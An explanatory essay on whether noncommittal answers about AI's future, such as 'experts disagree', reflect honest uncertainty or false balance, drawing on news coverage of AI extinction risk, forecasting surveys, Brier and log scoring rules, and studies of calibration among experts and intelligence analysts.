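# Hedged Answers About the Future of AI: Humility or False Balance

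## What a noncommittal answer about the future of AI looks like

People who ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) will soon transform or endanger the world often hear that nobody knows and that experts disagree. Both claims are usually true, but they fit nearly any state of the evidence. An answer is noncommittal if it leaves the listener with no idea which outcomes are more likely, as this one may. Forecasters, philosophers and scholars of journalism have each studied when such answers represent the evidence accurately and when they misrepresent it.

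The debate over whether AI could cause a catastrophe reached a wide public in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), reported an online panic as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more.

Forecasts about AI vary with how people define a few terms. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicts an even larger change over the next decade. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Existential risk from AI is the chance that AI causes human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

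A small survey of 103 AI researchers, run by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, shows how much depends on the definition of AGI. It defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks outside its training, at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the results, 22.3% of the researchers said that such a system already exists and 3.9% said that nobody can build one.

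### Two published examples

In *AI apocalypse or overblown hype?*, an explainer on the University of Melbourne's website, digital ethics lecturer Simon Coghlan and cyber security lecturer Shaanan Cohney ask whether AI is the beginning of the end for humanity. They answer, "We, along with the world's experts, are uncertain and divided." They then sort thinkers into an AI Safety camp that worries about large-scale catastrophe and an AI Ethics camp that worries about more immediate matters such as social justice. Later they describe a second split among experts, over technical progress. Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks language models are reaching their limits, while OpenAI head Sam Altman thinks the field is on its way to super AI.

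The Safety and Ethics camps do not hold opposite answers to Coghlan and Cohney's question, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and also think that biased software deserves more attention this year. The two lecturers report one number, a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction within three decades, from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who left Google in 2023 to speak freely. They do not say whether other researchers find that figure high, low or ordinary, or how many people belong to each camp.

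Coghlan and Cohney (2023) published an earlier version under the same title in June. It already included the two camps. They added the sentence about uncertain and divided experts in the later, undated revision, where they also write that the growing power of language models has surpassed even expert expectations.

Coghlan has been much less guarded on his own. When The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, asked five experts about existential risk, his reply began with a plain "No". He said he saw little evidence that a superintelligent AI capable of global devastation was coming any time soon. The Week's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* included that reply in October 2025, so his view may have changed since. A text by two authors may also end up vaguer than either of them would be alone.

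*Does AI pose an existential risk?*, by Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, introduces five experts' answers by noting that there is no consensus and that three of the five said no. A New Zealand site published the same answers under the headline *Two out of five experts say artificial intelligence will kill us all*. That headline reports the minority instead of the majority, and it presents a risk as a certainty.

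The other example is *Tech CEOs, AI Experts Warn of Existential Risk*, a page on the news site Improve the News. It covers a one-sentence statement that hundreds of scientists and executives, including Hinton and Altman, signed in May 2023. The statement called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (MPR News, *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI*, 2023). The editors present the reaction under the heading "The Spin". "Narrative A" is that advanced systems may become impossible to control and that policymakers must act. "Narrative B" is that AI can help with problems such as climate change and must keep to its current track. The third, the "Techno-skeptic narrative", is that experts exaggerate the risk and that AGI is far off, if it is attainable at all.

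Each paragraph is between 60 and 80 words long, and the editors don't indicate how many informed people hold each view or how good the evidence for it is. This is symmetric framing, which gives positions equal space and standing whatever the evidence for each. Only the techno-skeptic paragraph contradicts the signatories about the size of the risk. Narrative B is about policy, and a person could agree with it and still think extinction quite possible.

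The site, now called Verity, chose this format deliberately. Verity explains in its glossary that its editors try to "steelman" each narrative, or give the strongest arguments for it, and that they use the labels A to D only as a last resort, for disputes that fit no political division. In its FAQ, Verity calls it patronizing to assume that readers will fall for any poor argument they see. The editors can also attach a forecast from Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions, and the page on the extinction statement has a heading for one. So they do not claim that the narratives are equally likely to be true. But they class narratives as opinion, separate from facts, and the distance to AGI fits neither category well because it is a factual matter that nobody can yet look up.

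The format is also not a sign of indifference to the danger. Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the site, is president of the Future of Life Institute, which an entry for the Shorty Awards names as the site's main donor. In 2025, Improve the News' *AI Firms Urged to Assess Risks to Prevent Loss of Control* again paired a narrative of "very real danger" with one in which the extinction claim is "greatly exaggerated", again without weighting them.

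### Five kinds of hedge

A hedge is any wording that weakens or withholds commitment to a claim. Hedges differ in how much they reveal of what the speaker thinks, as answers to the question "Will AI do most AI research by 2030?" can show. Recent figures from Anthropic make that prospect seem less remote. In an article about a letter that the leaders of the UK's AI Security Institute sent to the prime minister in November 2026, Inc. Russia reported that Anthropic's Claude models did the main part of the work in 26% of the company's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

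| Kind of hedge | A reply to "Will AI do most AI research by 2030?" | Probabilities the speaker could privately hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability or range | "About 60%", or "somewhere from 40% to 70%" | About 60%, or 40% to 70% |
| Verbal qualifier | "It might" | Anything above zero |
| Attribution | "Experts disagree" | Anything |
| Two-sided list | "Coding scores are climbing fast, but computing power is scarce" | Anything |
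| Refusal to say | "Nobody can know that" | Anything, or none at all |

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has come close to answering the question with a probability. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he puts the chance of AI research and development with no human involvement at "60%+" by the end of 2028. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports his figure for 2027, which is 30%. His event differs slightly from the one in the question, because he means a system that could plausibly build its own successor alone, and a company might own such a system and still leave much of the research to people. Even so, his 2028 estimate leaves up to a 40% chance that he is wrong while rejecting the view that such a system is a remote prospect. Readers can plan around the estimate or dispute it. After 2028 they can add the result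 to his record and, across many forecasts, check his calibration, meaning whether things he called 60% likely happened about 60% of the time.

People who commit to a forecast can be proved wrong in public. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best system to score 33% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2030. The survey ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, and soon after it closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's set of problems. If the panel had said only that scores might rise, its answer could not have been proved wrong, but it also would not have revealed that experts were underestimating the pace.

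An answer can be imprecise and still be committed. Forecasters on Metaculus have put the arrival of the first "weakly general" AI system in June 2028, with a range from November 2026 to March 2032. Although that range spans more than five years, the forecast is still centred on this decade. People can also admit that they don't know and still give an estimate. In a note added to their scenario, Kokotajlo and his co-authors say they do not know exactly when AGI will arrive, but give 2027 as the single most likely year at the time of writing, with medians somewhat later. Including numbers doesn't guarantee a committed answer, though, since "between 1% and 99%" rules out almost nothing.

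"Might" and "may" are the most common hedges in headlines. In the headline of Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026), experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". One reader could take that as a 2% chance and another as a 50% chance, and both could call it true. A hedge is more useful when it comes with reasons. In the letter that Inc. Russia describes, the institute's leaders write that automated research could speed up progress as early as 2027, but admit that this is conjecture and that they do not know when the change will come or how large it will be. They give no probability, but they name obstacles that readers can watch: too little computing power, a shortage of new training data, and the inability of current models to interpret ambiguous results on their own.

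Someone who says that experts disagree is reporting other people's views and can leave out their own. Whether that helps depends on what they say next. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, wrote that automating AI research could transform the economy "but others are skeptical of such dramatic effects". Its staff then worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to ask 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, for their estimates. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Georgetown University's CSET on a July 2025 expert workshop, sets out where the participants agreed and disagreed about automated AI research, the assumptions behind their views, and what new evidence would help.

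The Cybernews survey shows how much the phrase "experts disagree" leaves out. Asked when AI systems will be able to improve themselves with little human help, 26.2% of the researchers said they already can, 21.4% said within two years, 35% said in three to 25 years, and 2.9% said never. "Experts disagree" is a correct summary of those answers, but it would be just as correct if half had said "already" and half "never". It also doesn't show who disagrees with whom. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, while American workers in general expect 28% of theirs. The staff know the systems better than most people, but they also do different work and have a stake in the company's success.

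Some noncommittal answers list arguments on both sides without reaching a verdict. *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), from the Washington State public-affairs broadcaster TVW, presents the risk of extinction this way. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that superintelligent AI built with current methods would go catastrophically wrong. "Some skeptics" reply that talk of doomsday distracts from present harms, and Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, appears as a critic of takeover fears. The only measure of wider opinion comes from Scher, who says the median researcher in a survey puts the chance that AI "kills us all" at about 10%. The reporter doesn't confirm the number or say how many researchers side with LeCun.

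Someone who declines to give a forecast may have thought hard about 2030 and concluded that no probability is justified, or may have a probability in mind and prefer to keep it private. The two replies sound the same, so it helps when the speaker specifies what the refusal covers. Clark gives odds for the automation of AI research but calls what lies beyond it a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future", so his reader knows where his forecast stops.

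Everyone sometimes uses the last four kinds of hedge innocently, and a busy scientist who says "it might" may not be dodging the question. But these hedges also help people who do want to dodge it. Coxon claims that this happens in the AI industry. According to Axios, in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear in private. This is one former employee's account of other people's motives, and outsiders have little means of checking it. A published probability would at least give them something to compare with the private remarks.

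### Two theses

Defenders of the noncommittal answer say it is often the honest one. They appeal to deep uncertainty, in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the model or the probabilities that describe the future. No earlier technology offers a close precedent for machines that do research on themselves. Even when experts forecast only progress on a benchmark, their numbers were overtaken within weeks. On this view, a speaker who says "60%" implies knowledge that nobody has, and listeners may rely on the figure far more than its basis justifies. "Nobody knows" is then accurate, and a more definite reply would be less truthful.

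Critics of symmetric framing reply that people can be very unsure of the future and still know a good deal about how evidence and opinion are distributed. Katja Grace, who co-wrote a survey of more than 2,700 AI experts, makes this point about extinction in Origo's *„A mesterséges intelligencia robotjai hamarosan eltörlik az emberiséget a Föld színéről* (2026), a Hungarian news report. She says people talk as if only a minority took the risk seriously, when the dispute among experts is more about whether it is 1% or 20%. A reader who hears of two camps will probably picture one that believes in the risk and one that doesn't. Scholars of journalism call it false balance to treat the sides of a factual question equally when the evidence or expert opinion is lopsided.

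False balance can also overstate support for the more alarmed side. Origo's report opens with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99.9% chance that AI destroys humanity within a century, and gives the survey's figure as 5%. An editor who presented these as Narrative A and Narrative B would make an outlying estimate look like the view of half the field.

A person can hold both theses at once, believing that no one can honestly name the year when AI will take over most AI research, and also that "two camps" is a poor description of what AI researchers think about extinction.

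## Calibration, and how an answer that never commits scores

We can learn a good deal about a weather forecaster by comparing several hundred probability forecasts with the weather that followed, but one dry day doesn't show that a 60% chance of rain was a bad forecast. Statisticians have rules for grading probabilities this way, and these rules also apply to someone who never leans towards yes or no.

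### How to grade a probability

Suppose a forecaster answers *n* yes/no questions, giving question *i* a probability $p_i$ of "yes", and the outcome $y_i$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, and it can be easy to achieve. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. This forecaster lacks resolution, which is how well probabilities separate the events that happen from those that don't.

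The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared gap between probability and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score, or log score, depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened:

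$$\text{Log score} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

Lower is better for the log score too, though some writers drop the minus sign, which reverses the scale. A 60% forecast scores 0.51 if the event happens and 0.92 if it doesn't. The two rules differ most at the extremes. The Brier score for a single answer can't exceed 1, but the log score is infinite if someone calls an event impossible and it happens.

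Both rules are strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. Under the Brier score, if you believe the chance is *q* but say *p*, your expected score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which equals $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. Only the first term depends on *p*, and it is zero only when *p* = *q*. Someone who thinks an event is 80% likely but says "fifty-fifty" to sound balanced should therefore expect a score 0.09 worse than if they had said 80%.

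In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) includes a compact derivation. Sort the questions into groups by the probability the forecaster gave. Group *k* holds a share $w_k$ of the questions, all with the answer $p_k$, and a fraction $q_k$ of them come out yes. By the same algebra as before, the average score within the group is $(p_k-q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k)$. Now average over the groups, with $\bar{y}$ for the fraction of yeses among all the questions, and the score breaks into three terms:

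$$\text{Brier} = \text{REL} - \text{RES} + \text{UNC}$$

REL, the reliability term, is $\sum_k w_k(q_k-p_k)^2$. RES, the resolution, is $\sum_k w_k(\bar{y}-q_k)^2$. UNC, the uncertainty in the questions themselves, is $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$.

Despite its name, the reliability term measures miscalibration, so a low value is good. Resolution improves the score, and it grows as the groups' outcomes move away from the overall average. The uncertainty term depends only on the questions. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) shows that this term equals the score from answering every question with the overall average, so a forecaster beats that score only if resolution exceeds the reliability term. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split to every proper score, including the log score.

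High resolution alone doesn't make a forecaster good. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that is certain and wrong every time. Its resolution is as high as possible, and a listener who reversed each answer would always be right, but its reliability term and Brier score are both 1.

### One hundred questions

In a hypothetical set of 100 yes/no questions, 50 have a true 80% chance of a yes, the other 50 have a 20% chance, and an informed person can tell which are which. On average, 40 of the likely ones and 10 of the unlikely ones come out yes, or half of all the questions.

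People who answer 50% to everything are perfectly calibrated on these questions. Each answer is off by one half, so their Brier score is 0.25. People who answer 80% to some questions and 20% to the rest are also perfectly calibrated, and they score 0.16. A pundit who sorts the questions just as well but answers 100% and 0% is wrong about 20 times and scores 0.20, which is still better than answering 50% to everything.

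Under the log score, the pundit comes last, because one wrong answer given with certainty makes the total infinite. Even with forecasts of 99% and 1%, the pundit would score 0.93, worse than the 0.69 for always answering 50%. Whether a brash forecaster beats a noncommittal one therefore depends partly on the scoring rule and partly on how predictable the outcomes are. Under the Brier score, certainty beats a constant 50% only when the favoured side wins more than 75% of the time.

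If the chances are instead 90% for the first 50 questions and 50% for the rest, 70 come out yes on average. People who always say 50% still score 0.25, but they are no longer calibrated, because 70% of the events they gave a 50% chance happened. Their reliability term is (0.5 − 0.7)², or 0.04.

| True chances | Answers given | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Log score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
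| 80% and 20% | Always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 80% and 20% | 100% and 0% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 | Infinite |
| 90% and 50% | Always 50% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% and 50% | Always 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% and 50% | 90% and 50% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.51 |

A constant answer always has zero resolution, because it puts all the questions into one group. It is miscalibrated only when it fails to match the share of yeses, which depends partly on how the questions are worded. If a list pairs every question with its negation, such as "Will AI do most AI research by 2030?" and "Will AI fail to do most AI research by 2030?", exactly half of the answers must be yes. A constant 50% is then perfectly calibrated even if the evidence on every topic is overwhelming, so good calibration is no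 evidence that a constant hedge was justified.

### Why nobody can score "it could happen"

Unlike someone who answers "fifty-fifty," a speaker who says only that AI "could" do most AI research by 2030 gives no value for $p_i$ in either formula, so somebody else has to choose one.

Professional forecasters have the same problem. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied reports by a Canadian government intelligence unit whose analysts attached numbers to their forecasts in internal drafts. About 16% of the unconditional forecasts had no number because they used words such as "could" or "might", which were too imprecise to translate into one. When Mandel and Barnes counted those as 50%, the analysts' average Brier score worsened from 0.074 to 0.097. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, they could code only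 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts. The forecasts they coded used terms such as "likely", which they could convert into numbers, so hedged wording can still be scored.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, makes a similar complaint about public debate in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) and in *Superforecasting* (2015), which he wrote with Dan Gardner. Pundits who say what may happen, without giving a date or probability, can claim afterwards to have seen it coming, and their audience never learns whose judgement is good. Tetlock avoided this vagueness in his own research by having experts rate three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, such as whether a government would lose, retain or strengthen its position at the next election, according to Collins's notes on the book, *Expert Political judgment*.

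Researchers have also tried to score vague forecasts by asking readers what probability the text implies and grading that, as in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*. But readers may substitute their own opinions. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, a commentary on a study that used this method, reports a strong correlation between the probabilities people read into intelligence reports and their personal forecasts. To the extent that readers substitute their own opinions, the score measures their judgement instead of the author's.

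### What forecasters lose by rounding

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed among themselves that Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro, but they told President Kennedy in writing that the invasion plan had "a fair chance of success". After the landing at the Bay of Pigs failed, the 30% estimate would have received a Brier score of 0.09, but "a fair chance" can't be scored. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) begins with this episode and then measures how much accuracy such vagueness loses.

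Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence agency sponsored from 2011. The 1,832 participants gave percentages on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date. Friedman's team replaced each percentage with the midpoint of the band it fell in and scored the forecasts again. One version used two bands, to imitate phrases like "we judge", which imply little more than that a claim is probably true. Another used three, to imitate low, moderate and high confidence, and another used seven, to imitate a scale of terms from "remote" to "almost certain". The table gives the average rise in the Brier score for each version. The seven bands are of equal width.

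| Forecasters | Brier score before rounding | Seven bands | Three bands | Two bands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | +0.5% | +5.9% | +15.0% |
| Everyone | 0.153 | +1.9% | +11.8% | +31.4% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | +3.3% | +17.8% | +48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | +40.4% | +236.1% | +562.0% |

Superforecasters, the top 2% each year, lost the most from rounding because their forecasts were the most accurate. If someone gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen, the score is 0.0004, and rounding the forecast to 25% worsens it to 0.0625. A few such questions raise the average, and when forecasts were rounded to two bands, superforecasters' median loss was 142%.

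Rounding to a single band would turn every forecast into 50% and every score into 0.25. Friedman and colleagues didn't round that coarsely, but even untrained people working alone averaged a better score, 0.189. They evidently knew something about these questions, and answering "nobody knows" would have left that knowledge out.

The results don't support false precision either. For most people, rounding forecasts to seven bands barely worsened their scores, so a speaker who says "likely" on an agreed scale tells listeners nearly as much as one who says "67%". Rounding even slightly improved the typical score for forecasts close to 0% or 100%, where ordinary participants tended to be too sure. The study simulated vagueness by rounding numerical forecasts, because vague words couldn't have been scored.

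### Experts who were too sure

Tetlock's project on political experts ran for almost 20 years. In a radio interview, Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he says the main finding was that when the experts were 90% confident that something would happen, it happened about 70% of the time. Treated as answers to yes/no questions, those forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same score the experts would have got by saying "fifty-fifty" each time.

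An earlier article by Tetlock reported worse calibration. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's post *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence* on his blog, Bet On It, experts who claimed to be at least 80% certain were right only 45% of the time. Experts who were wrong often said they had been "almost right", but those who were right very rarely conceded that they had been almost wrong.

Caplan also objects that Tetlock made experts look worse than they are by leaving out easy questions. In Bet On It's *Tackling Tetlock*, he argues that the results show overconfidence only on relatively difficult and controversial matters. This is a fair defence of expertise in general, but it does little to defend AI forecasters, whose questions are nearly all difficult and controversial.

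Government officials show the same bias. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each official estimated how likely it was that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that officials called 90% likely were true 57% of the time. The average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of the officials scored worse than if they had answered 50% every time. The officials answered the survey quickly, and most questions were about present facts, but they were even more overconfident in the 2,546 forecasts in the data.

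People can be just as unrealistic about their own projects. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, researchers running trials gave them an average 72.2% chance of closing on time, but only 13.4% did. Their Brier score on that question was 0.52, more than twice that of a constant 50% forecast.

This is the best evidence in favour of the noncommittal answer, since many of these people would have done better to say "I don't know". But Friedman found that the officials could reliably tell which statements were more likely to be true. Their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge. He advises them to treat something they think likely as closer to 60% than 90%, which corrects the bias while still letting them show which way they lean. The benefit over pure hedging can be small. On the statements that officials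 called 90% likely, an answer of 60% would have scored 0.246, against 0.250 for "fifty-fifty" and 0.354 for their actual answer.

He also tested whether a warning would help, by having a randomly chosen group spend about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident. They scored 0.274 on average, against 0.291 for those who hadn't read it, which is an improvement, but still worse than always answering 50%.

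Tetlock blames the media for some of the overconfidence. In the interview he imagines a producer choosing between an expert who confidently predicts a fundamentalist coup in Saudi Arabia and one who says "on the one hand" and "on the other hand". The producer picks the first, though pundits like the second are better forecasters on average. Tetlock calls the bold pundit a hedgehog, who explains everything by one big idea, and the cautious one a fox, who draws on many small ones. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, notes that foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination (also called resolution).

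After laying out both sides, Tetlock's cautious expert concludes that the status quo will probably continue and that the chance of major change is low. That is a forecast that anyone can score once the period is over, so this result does not support answers that only list the two sides.

### Analysts who were not sure enough

The Canadian analysts made the opposite error. Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 of the analysts' forecasts, mostly about the Middle East and Africa, from reports written between 2005 and 2011. The analysts chose from nine probabilities between 0 and 10 out of 10, and outside experts judged what had happened. In Murphy's terms, the average Brier score of 0.074 was reliability (0.016) minus resolution (0.182) plus uncertainty (0.240). Resolution was therefore 76% of its maximum, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's study.

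The limited miscalibration came mainly from underconfidence, since events that the analysts called likely happened even more often than they said. Mandel and Barnes tried moving the forecasts to more extreme points on the same scale, so that 75% became 90% and 90% became certainty. The typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They warn other organisations not to do the same without first studying their own forecasting records. The change is also risky under the log score, because a single miss among the forecasts raised from 90% to certainty would make the score infinite.

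The analysts were most underconfident about difficult questions and about the ones that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suspect this is because analysts have to defend their judgements to managers and sceptical officials, while Tetlock's experts knew that he would analyse their answers anonymously. The analysts' high accuracy may also be part of the explanation. They were on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases, and it is hard to be overconfident when you are correct most of the time, according to an article in the magazine Policy Options.

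Underconfidence is also a problem. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* criticizes intelligence training for warning analysts about overconfidence while virtually ignoring underconfidence, and raises the concern that blanket warnings will add too much uncertainty to assessments. Telling everyone to be humbler would have improved the calibration of most of Friedman's officials but worsened that of the Canadian analysts.

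Even so, the Canadian analysts usually made clear which outcome they expected. Few of their forecasts fell between 40% and 60%.

### Forecasts that come due too late

All of this evidence comes from forecasts that could be checked fairly soon. Good Judgment Project participants made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say the data can't show how precision affects accuracy over several years. The Canadian forecasts looked up to about a year ahead. Nobody has a comparable record for thirty-year forecasts about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

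Even after a forecast's deadline passes, a single outcome can't settle who judged the evidence better. If Jack Clark's estimate of at least 60% for fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 counts as 60%, he will score 0.16 if it happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, while someone who said "fifty-fifty" will score 0.25 either way. For slow or contested questions, there may be no agreed result. Mandel and Barnes couldn't clearly classify the outcome of about 20% of the forecasts that had numbers, and "AGI" is vaguer than most events in an intelligence report.

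Extinction forecasts are a special case because nobody would be left to score them if extinction happened. While people survive, a forecaster who said 0% has a perfect score and one who said 10% has a slightly worse one, even if 10% was the better estimate.

One partial remedy is to ask about indicators, near-term events that are more likely if the distant outcome is coming than if it isn't. Suppose someone gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance. They think a particular warning sign has a 60% chance of appearing within two years if catastrophe is coming and a 30% chance if it isn't. If the sign appears, Bayes' rule raises their 10% to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.27), or about 18%. If it doesn't, the figure falls to about 6%. Their estimates also commit them to a 33% chance that the sign will appear, a forecast anyone can score in two years.

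People who disagree about the distant future can use such questions to find where their expectations for the next few years diverge. One they could use is the Forecasting Research Institute's question about the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro. But the scores test only the short-term forecasts. No one can check the 60% and the 30% that connect the sign to catastrophe, and a person could predict every benchmark result correctly and still be wrong about what the results imply.

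Another remedy is the conditional forecast, such as "if X happens, the chance of Y is 40%". Forecasters can break a distant claim into steps, multiplying the chance of X by the chance of Y given X to get the chance of both. If X happens soon, they can score the forecast of Y separately from the forecast of X. About 15% of the judgements in the Canadian reports were conditional, and Mandel and Barnes left them out of their scoring. If X never happens, the conditional forecast can't be scored, so people can make bold ones at little risk by choosing conditions they don't expect to be met. In "if AI takes over AI research, the chance of human extinction within fifty years is 10%", the condition may be met within a few years, but the forecast would still take decades to resolve.

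## Deep uncertainty as a reason not to commit

Scoring rules only work on probabilities, and for a century some economists have argued that certain questions have none worth giving. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Frank Knight separated risk, where people can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. A champagne maker, for example, doesn't know which bottles will burst but knows roughly how many will, and can budget for the loss. Knight thought people could measure odds either by calculation, as with dice, or by counting similar cases, as insurers do. He called any other probability judgement an estimate, because it concerned a situation too unusual to group with others.

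John Maynard Keynes published *A Treatise on Probability* in the same year. He argued that some probabilities have no numerical value, and that people can't always tell which of two is greater. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, there may be no right answer to whether rain is more likely than not. In a 1937 article he named the prospect of a European war and the obsolescence of a new invention among the matters about which "we simply do not know", and observed that people have to act anyway.

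"Deep uncertainty" is a later term for much the same predicament. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation defined it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Their definition covers ignorance or disagreement about the model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. Because disagreement is enough, two people with confident but conflicting forecasts can face deep uncertainty if they must make a decision together.

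Lempert and his colleagues offer a way to choose a policy without waiting for a better forecast. They simulate how a policy would perform in many possible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. They prefer a policy that does tolerably well in most futures to one that is best only if a single forecast comes true. Analysts can then ask how likely the bad futures would have to be to change the decision. If a safeguard costs 1 unit in every future and prevents a loss of 50 units in the bad ones, its expected benefit exceeds its cost whenever the bad ones have more than a 2% chance. People who can't agree on a probability may still agree that it is above 2%.

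Applied to AI, these ideas support an argument for the noncommittal answer:

1. No set of past cases, tested theory or forecasting record yields reliable probabilities for transformative AI, or for extinction caused by AI.
2. A number without such backing misleads the people who hear it.
3. So an honest speaker withholds the number.

### Where a probability could come from

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for the first step, though only about extinction. Their *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) argues that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, which are close to Knight's categories.

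One way to estimate a risk is by induction from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, called a reference class. The choice of class is always partly a judgement, but for car accidents the estimates might differ by only 20% or so. Choosing a class is harder for political events. Greece's possible exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. For extinction by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or lose control of one.

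A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a trusted model. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they can extrapolate how often large ones hit from thousands of recorded small impacts, and physics gives a rough threshold for the size that would ruin agriculture worldwide. A similar model for AI would have to include technical progress and government. Several researchers have tried to estimate the computing power AGI needs by assuming that it matches the human brain's. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption far weaker than anything in the asteroid calculation. It is also irrelevant to whether people would lose control of AGI.

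That leaves subjective probability, the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call such probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The high end of the experts' estimates was still at least 100 times the low end of the superforecasters'. The participants' written reasons contained a lot of speculation about how an AI might behave and almost no quantitative modelling.

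Someone who can't explain a judgement may still have a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections is poor evidence of skill at forecasting extinction, and that the usual scores barely penalize people who overestimate the chance of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true chance of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. If the true chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the two answer different questions, the better forecaster would need on the order of a hundred million questions to have a 95% chance of getting the better log score, and a trillion for the Brier score.

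These totals depend heavily on the set-up, because most of the noise comes from giving the two people different questions. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events rarer than 1%, and a similar calculation shows that roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. If every question were about such a rare event, about 1,000 would be enough. Researchers could therefore detect the habit of overrating rare events, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "empirically undetectable". However, a good record on floods or bankruptcies would still be weak evidence of judgement about AI.

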